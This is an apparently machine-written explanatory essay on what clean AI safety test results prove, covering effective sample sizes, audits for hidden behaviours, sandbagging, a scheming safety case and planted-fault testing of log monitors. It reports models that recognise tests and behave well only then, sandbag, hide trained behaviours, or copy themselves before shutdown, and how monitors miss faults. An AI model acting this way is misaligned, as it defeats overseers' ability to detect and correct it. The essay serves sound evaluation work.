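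One campaign might succeed against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, and another against 90% of risky models but few acceptable ones. The two look equally powerful if the testers report only the success rate against risky models. But five failed campaigns of the first kind would be weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign of the second kind.

These rates are invented to illustrate the formula. Real testers would have to measure $q_1$ with a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe. (The mandarin served the same purpose for Mazor's shopper.) Testers would also have to run the test on models they have good reason to consider acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories often build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

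### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that each trial is a fresh draw. Test prompts often come in families that share a template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse its relatives. With $m$ prompts per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between responses within a family, the usual correction gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

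If 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. When no failures are found, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate instead of 0.58%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for formal reports.

People can also count the wrong thing. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* gives a second upper limit of 5.4% for the same clean result by counting its 20 components separately under different conditions, which makes 54 cases. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components. Similarly, a tester who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials.

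A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a more serious problem. Suppose a risky model has a chance $s$ of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout, and an acceptable model never fails. A clean result then multiplies the odds of risk by

$$\Lambda = s + (1-s)(1-q_1)^n,$$

which can't fall below $s$ however many prompts the testers use. If $s$ is 30% and the model otherwise fails 1% of the time, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by 0.304, compared with 0.005 for a model that never recognises the test. A million prompts would get no further than 0.30. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information: if one strategy determines all of a model's answers, more answers can't reveal more than the strategy does.

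A positive control doesn't solve this problem if the known unsafe model can't recognise tests, because the test will then seem more sensitive than it is for a model that can. It therefore helps to measure directly how well a model recognises tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage of safety research and examined how well they could distinguish a test from real use.

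The trials also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. A clean result on one kind of prompt puts no upper bound on the failure rate for another kind unless there is some reason to expect the model to treat them alike. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the test sets are meant to imitate attacks rather than ordinary questions.

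### Audits for hidden behaviour

In an alignment audit, a person or an AI agent investigates a model for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what the behaviour is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such audits succeed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. Combining these options gave 56 models.

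The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could submit up to ten guesses after each investigation. The audit counted as a success if another model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many opening passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent did worst on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it, with a success rate of 22.2% averaged over all the tools.

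Every model in these audits had a planted behaviour, and the auditor's instructions said so. They also told it to keep looking even if it was certain it had found the behaviour, and to aim for close to the maximum number of guesses. AuditBench therefore measures how often an auditor finds a hidden behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. In Kaur's terms, it estimates $q_1$ but not $q_0$.

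This makes it impossible to say how much a clean audit by the same agent would prove. If the agent found the hidden behaviour in 58% of affected models and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would multiply the odds of a hidden behaviour by 0.42. If it also raised an alarm for 40% of unaffected models, the factor would be 0.70. False alarms may be a problem, because one tool that altered models' internal states to make them more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. Agents with this tool followed false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

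Repeating an audit also helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten runs would all miss the behaviour only about 1% of the time. But the chance depends heavily on the behaviour. With chat access alone, the agent found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, ten runs would all miss it about half the time. With either of two other tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on those models, so changing the method was far more useful than repeating it.

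Sheshadri and colleagues also report a convincing clean result. They found that a mistake in their training data had taught some models to invent the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the models and sampled 200 responses to each of 20 prompts. Before the correction, the worst-affected model had invented a message in 66.3% of responses. Afterwards, a classifier flagged 0.6%, all of which the researchers found to be false alarms. The same test had caught the fault so often before that the later clean result is strong evidence that the fault was gone, at least in its original form. Even with a single response per prompt, a model with the old failure rate would have had less than one chance in a billion of passing.

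### When auditors do meet harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that hid nothing. One team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were hiding something, but was not allowed to train them.

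The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two that were sandbagging, so the only model they didn't flag was sandbagging. When they could also train the models, they caught the one they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Five models are far too few to estimate error rates, and the first team deliberately made the harmless ones look suspicious. Still, the game shows why audits need harmless models. If the auditors had investigated only the two sandbagging models, they would have caught one in the first round, and nobody would have learned how unreliable their alarms were.

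### Auditors that cannot provoke the harm

A clean result may also reflect a weak auditor. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) argue that AI auditors often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful work, so estimates of a model's catastrophic risk come out too low. They present this as motivation for their project, not as a measured result.

Their own results show how much depends on the auditor. They trained a model to act as a manipulative and persistent user and had it ask coding agents to do tasks based on real criminal cases. The agents often refused direct requests, but when this auditor persisted over several turns and rephrased what they had refused, the refusal rate fell to zero for all eight models tested. Testers who had stopped after a direct request could have concluded that the agents were much safer than they were.

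If an auditor succeeds against every model, its success rate can't distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one, so Song and Qi also need the severity scores they gave to the agents' work.

The model under test can also be too weak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which a model gets a task and an opportunity, not needed for the task, to weaken some control over the model. In one scenario, the model could copy itself elsewhere before a planned shutdown. Several of the comparison models got the best possible score, 0, but they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work and never considered copying themselves. Their score is no evidence of what they would do if they noticed, and a more capable successor probably would notice.

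### From failed tests to a missing ability

A developer can argue that a model is unable to do harm, rather than unwilling. Google DeepMind did this in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Gemini had done poorly on tests of both.

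Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the comparison behind Kaur's ratio, but the reviewers gave their verdicts in words because they considered numbers too subjective. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini lacked the behaviour the tests measured, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

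One reason is that the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it uses tools badly, gives up too soon, or understands its situation but chooses not to act on it. A model that was aware enough to be dangerous might even fail on purpose. The reviewers object that DeepMind assumes this isn't happening, when its argument needs to rule it out.

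The evidence on stealth was mixed. The reviewers considered two of the five tests informative, including one in which the model had to cover its tracks. Two others gave weak evidence in the opposite direction. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

Barrett and colleagues also argue that tests of behaviour alone can't justify a decision with such high stakes. Engineers who build systems that could cause severe harm often aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

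That comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepMind, which claimed that the model lacked an ability, not that it had a low failure rate. A few tests can be good evidence that an ability is missing if anyone who had it would nearly always pass. For example, if someone can't read a single line of a simple French text, we can conclude that they don't know French without testing them on three billion more. DeepMind's human results act as a positive control because they show that people can do the tasks. But there were few of them, and they can't show whether the tests would detect a model that was hiding its ability. The objections about overlapping tests and deliberate failure therefore seem stronger than the one based on a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

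DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply. It had already acknowledged several of the same doubts in its original paper, including that the tests might be too specific and that a model might underperform on purpose, but it still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, their standard was stricter than it needed to be.

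### How developers word their results

A statement that testers observed no harmful output is of little use without the number of trials. Kaur looked at nine documents that AI companies had published about their models and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore work out the failure rate per prompt but not per response, although a user receives only one response at a time.

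Recent system cards often describe a model's alignment by comparing it with an earlier model. Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that "in tests of its behavior, Mythos 5 is roughly comparable to Opus 4.8." Anthropic is careful to refer only to behaviour in tests. But the comparison sets no upper limit on how often either model misbehaves, and if the tests miss a certain kind of failure, they may miss it in both.

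Anthropic later investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including Mythos 5, and concluded that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. This is reasonable, because a failure that the audits missed is evidence about the audits as well as the model. Earlier clean results from similar audits therefore deserve less weight too.

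Some papers word their clean results more carefully. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* reports its result under the heading "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count" and adds that the bound doesn't cover untested kinds of component. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their checks on the retrained models "cannot rule out subtler unintended behaviors". A company with a clean result on 520 prompts could state its limits in two sentences: "We saw no harmful output in 520 independent prompts of this kind, which rules out a failure rate above 0.57% at the 95% level. In 45 of 50 runs, the same test flagged a model that we knew to be unsafe." The 45 of 50 figure is invented, but readers would need a real one to judge the clean result.

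## How to test a system that reports absence

To measure how often a monitor misses faults, an operator needs records whose faults are already known. Real records rarely meet this condition, so operators usually plant faults and count how many the monitor catches. That count supports a report that nothing was found only if the operator also knows what the report claims, what the records contain and how often the monitor flags runs that have no faults.

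### The steps of an audit

Suppose a company's AI agents pay refunds to customers, and a monitor that reads their logs reports that it found no improper refunds. Auditing this monitor takes six steps.

1. Fix the scope of the claim. The company writes down which refunds count as improper and which agents and dates the report covers. It does this before it sees any results, so that nobody can redefine the claim to fit them.
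2. Confirm what the records cover. Someone makes test refunds by every route the agents could use and looks for them in the logs. If a refund made on the payment provider's website leaves no entry, the report can't cover such refunds.
3. Plant known faults of each kind, including omissions. One copy of a correct log might lack the eligibility check, and another might show a refund of the wrong amount.
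4. Run the clean twins with the same settings, in separate calls. Some extra copies should contain a harmless edit, to show whether the editing itself causes flags.
5. Measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of fault.
6. Check the monitor's own log to see what it examined. A clean verdict on a transcript that the monitor never opened doesn't count.

### A worked model from clinical agents

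Ghafouri followed most of these steps in the November 2026 study of judges for agents that work with hospital records. The study started with 300 tasks that physicians wrote for MedAgentBench, a benchmark with a simulated record system. Only three required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more that did. Two open-weight models did every task twice, which produced 1,260 runs.

More than half of these runs failed the benchmark's own grader. To serve as a clean twin, a run had to pass both the grader and a stricter rule-based program, which checked, for example, that the agent had the right patient, looked up the required laboratory result and reported only values found in the record. Where no agent run was suitable, Ghafouri scripted a correct one. Of the 193 clean runs in the final set, 56 were scripted, including 32 of the 34 with a medication order.

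Each of the 416 faulty copies contains one of eight kinds of fault. Six open-weight models judged every run separately. The table shows the percentage of faulty runs the models flagged when they had the full log and instructions to check each step.

| Fault | Runs | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
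| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 99 | 100 | 30 |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 78 | 85 | 100 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49 | 35 | 70 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| All faults | 416 | 84 | 87 | 71 |

The judges and the checker missed different faults, so together they caught 97%. The remaining 3% must all have been misreported values, because either the checker or a majority of the judges caught every fault of the other seven kinds. They therefore missed about 12 of the 60 misreported values, a recall of about 80%. An operator who had planted only the other seven kinds would have measured a recall of 100%.

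The checker's false-alarm rate remains unknown. Only runs that passed the checker were used as clean twins, so it could not flag any of them. An operator who uses a program to select clean runs needs a separate set of runs to test that program.

The skipped laboratory checks show why each kind of fault needs its own clean twins. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with skipped checks, but Ghafouri reports a paired flag difference (the flag rate for faulty runs minus the rate for their clean twins) of 0.74 or less for missing steps. The judges must therefore have flagged at least a fifth of the clean twins, although they flagged only 6% of all clean runs. Ghafouri had predicted that missing actions would be easier to detect than wrong values, but found the reverse.

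The study also varied what the judges saw but kept the instructions the same. The next table shows the paired flag difference for faults that change the agent's final answer and for faults that leave it unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
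| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The record system's responses helped most with misreported values, because without them a judge has nothing to compare the value with. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered the difference for these faults by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning often repeated the false value. In nine of 40 clean verdicts reviewed, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the value contradicted the record but still let the error pass.

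Neither medical training nor voting reliably improved the judging. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 trained for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. Combining all six judges raised the paired flag difference only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. The harmless edits made little difference, so the judges weren't simply reacting to signs of editing.

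Ghafouri also ran the checker on unmodified runs, and it flagged nine of the 587 that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but never looked up the laboratory result that would have justified that decision. The grader had also accepted all 38 runs with a planted skipped check, so in this case the planted faults revealed a weakness that also appeared in unmodified runs. But the study's tasks were short, and no clinician reviewed its ratings of potential harm.

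### Tying claims to log entries

Ghafouri's checker compares the agent's report with the log. If the agent reports an order, the checker looks for that order among the agent's calls. This is how it caught all 60 orders that agents had reported but never placed.

An operator can likewise require a monitor to cite the log entry for every statement that something happened, such as "the agent confirmed eligibility before paying". A program would then check that the entry exists, concerns the right refund and comes before the payment. FLINT, the code-review tool, similarly accepts a permission check only after a program has verified it.

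A statement that something did not happen has no entry to cite, but a program can still check the monitor's coverage by comparing two lists, the entries in scope and the entries that appeared in the monitor's input. Any entry on only the first list goes into the report as unexamined. The operator's software should make both lists, since a monitor that overclaims could also overstate what it read.

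This comparison shows that the text reached the monitor but not that the monitor understood it, so the audit still needs planted faults.

### What 3,000 clean transcripts rule out

Suppose the company plants 30 faults and the monitor catches 27. Its measured recall is 90%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. The monitor then reads 3,000 real transcripts and flags none.

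Software testers have long used planted faults to estimate how many real ones a program contains, a technique called fault seeding. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) measures the effectiveness of testing as $s/S$, where $S$ is the number of planted faults and $s$ is the number that the testers found. If the testers also found $k$ real faults, at the same rate, the program originally had about $kS/s$ real faults. When $k$ is zero, this estimate is zero however poor the testing was, so a report that no real faults were found should instead give an upper limit on how many there could be.

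Let $p$ be the share of transcripts that contain a fault and $r$ the monitor's recall. A randomly chosen transcript then has a chance $pr$ of containing a fault that the monitor flags. The chance of no such flag in $n$ independent transcripts is $(1-pr)^n$. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

$$(1-pr)^n = 0.05, \qquad pr \approx \frac{3}{n}, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n \times r}.$$

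With perfect recall, the limit for 3,000 transcripts would be 0.1%. With the lower end of the interval, it is

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000 \times 0.74} = 0.135\%,$$

or about 0.14%, which is four transcripts in 3,000. (Because both the recall and the clean result are uncertain, the confidence in this limit is at least about 92.5% rather than 95%.)

Planting more faults of the same kinds would improve the limit only slightly. If the monitor caught 270 of 300, the lower end of the interval would rise to 86% and the limit would fall to 0.12%. The company would do better to plant a wider variety of faults.

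The overall figure can also hide poor recall on one type of fault. Suppose the 30 faults were ten wrong amounts, ten refunds to the wrong customer and ten skipped eligibility checks, and all three misses were skipped checks. Recall on skipped checks would then be 70%, with a lower end of about 40%, and the limit for that fault alone would be 0.25%.

The formula gives no limit for actions outside the log or for a kind of fault that the monitor never catches, because recall is zero in both cases. If the company didn't plant that kind of fault, it doesn't know $r$ for it and can't calculate a limit. The 0.14% therefore applies only to recorded faults that are about as easy to find as the planted ones, in about the same mix.

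It can also be a warning sign if the monitor flags nothing at all. If it had flagged one of the 30 clean twins during the test, the company should expect about 100 false alarms in 3,000 transcripts. Getting none would suggest that the threshold had changed or the monitor wasn't running properly. The company could check by continuing to add planted faults to the live traffic.

### Whether planted faults are easier than real ones

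The most serious objection to this method is that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Software researchers have studied this for decades through mutation testing, which makes many small changes to a program, called mutants, and measures the share that a set of tests detects. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains that testers should leave these out of the score. Likewise, an operator should confirm that each planted fault really is a fault and shows in the log.

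Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, when they added a test that exposed the fault, the test suite also caught more mutants. Better rules for making mutants could have covered some of the rest, including omitted calls and arguments. But 17% of all the faults resembled no mutant that such rules could produce, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) similarly warns that standard mutants may overrepresent simple bugs and underrepresent algorithmic ones.

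*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, an older study, found that planted errors were about as hard to find as real ones overall. Researchers planted one error at a time in 17 Pascal programs written independently for the same task, which gave 408 faulty versions. Errors of the same type varied widely in how hard they were to find, so one or two examples reveal little about a type. Occasionally a planted error corrected a real one.

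Mahmud's hardware reviewers missed 5.6% of real bugs and 1.8% of artificial ones. Recall was therefore 94.4% on real bugs and 98.2% on artificial ones, a difference that barely changes the limit for a large batch. But the reviewers were about three times as likely to miss a real bug, so a single approval is much weaker evidence than one would conclude from the artificial bugs.

Airports test baggage screeners during live work by adding pictures of bombs, guns or knives to X-ray images of real baggage and recording how often the screeners notice. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from one European airport, where screeners had detected 88% of the fictional threats. The 51 raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object,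 and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overestimates detection of real threats but still helps to compare screeners. They also found that placing the threats in bags makes the test more realistic. Only 8% of those images looked unrealistic, compared with 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray. The equivalent for agent logs would be to plant faults in long, cluttered runs where they could plausibly occur.

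At 40% recall on real refund faults, the limit in the example would be 0.25%, and at 20% it would be 0.5%. A company could publish these figures alongside the 0.14%. It could also check recall on real faults discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints, by counting how many the monitor had flagged. That sample would have its own bias, because customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received.

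### When the reviewer recognises the test

A monitor may also read more carefully, or flag more readily, when it recognises a planted fault as a test. Airport screening offers good evidence that people do this. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with fake bombs and weapons. In 2015 a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local TSA staff had run them, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

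The TSA then had headquarters staff repeat some of the local tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that in each of three six-month periods, detection rates at checkpoints were still higher in the locally run tests than in the headquarters tests, by more than the TSA's standard allowed. The exact rates are classified. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew about a test because local officials always used the same bag. In the tests GAO observed, screeners passed every one run locally and failed many of those run by headquarters.

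The monitor might recognise a planted log by its edits. To check for this, an operator can train a simple classifier to tell harmlessly edited logs from untouched ones. If the classifier succeeds, the monitor may be able to tell them apart too, and the operator needs a better way of planting faults. The operator should also have someone outside the team that runs the monitor plant some of the faults, and mix them into ordinary traffic.

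Planted tests also fail when nobody checks that they are running. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of US airports sent the TSA no results from their fictional threat images. GAO reports that the TSA had switched the images off on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and that some older machines couldn't upload their results.

### The form of an honest report

Accountants use standard wording to show how much checking they did. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the matter itself. For limited assurance, the accountant accepts a higher risk and reports only whether the work turned up anything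 that suggested a material misstatement. Omissions count as misstatements at both levels. If the accountant can't reach the required level and a qualified conclusion wouldn't be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

The claim "there were no improper refunds" resembles reasonable assurance and needs much stronger evidence than "the monitor found no improper refunds in these logs", which resembles limited assurance. The table shows what a report on the example could contain.

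| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the monitor looked for | Wrong amounts, refunds to the wrong customer and skipped eligibility checks |
| Where it looked | All 3,000 refund logs from November; a program confirmed that every entry reached the monitor |
| Method | One model call per log, with the refund procedure and instructions to check each step |
| Measured recall | 27 of 30 planted faults: 10 of 10 wrong amounts, 10 of 10 wrong customers, 7 of 10 skipped checks |
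| False alarms | None in 30 clean twins |
| Result | No flags, which puts the rate of such faults below about 0.14% if real ones are as easy to find as the planted ones |
| Not examined | Refunds made on the payment provider's website, and any other kind of fault |

Careful wording doesn't guarantee that the reporter did the work. Audits of company accounts aim for reasonable assurance, yet the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), often finds that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion. This was true of 26% of the Big Four firms' inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates don't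 describe all audits.

The fall to 8% is hard to interpret for the same reason that a monitor's silence is. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that the drop from 2024 was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. But the auditors may have improved or the inspectors may have changed how they work, and the number of findings can't show which.

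A monitor's operator can avoid this ambiguity by repeating the planted-fault test whenever the model, prompt or software changes. Mohammadi's judge flagged far fewer faulty runs two months later, although only the software running the model had been updated. The report should therefore give the monitor's version and the test date.
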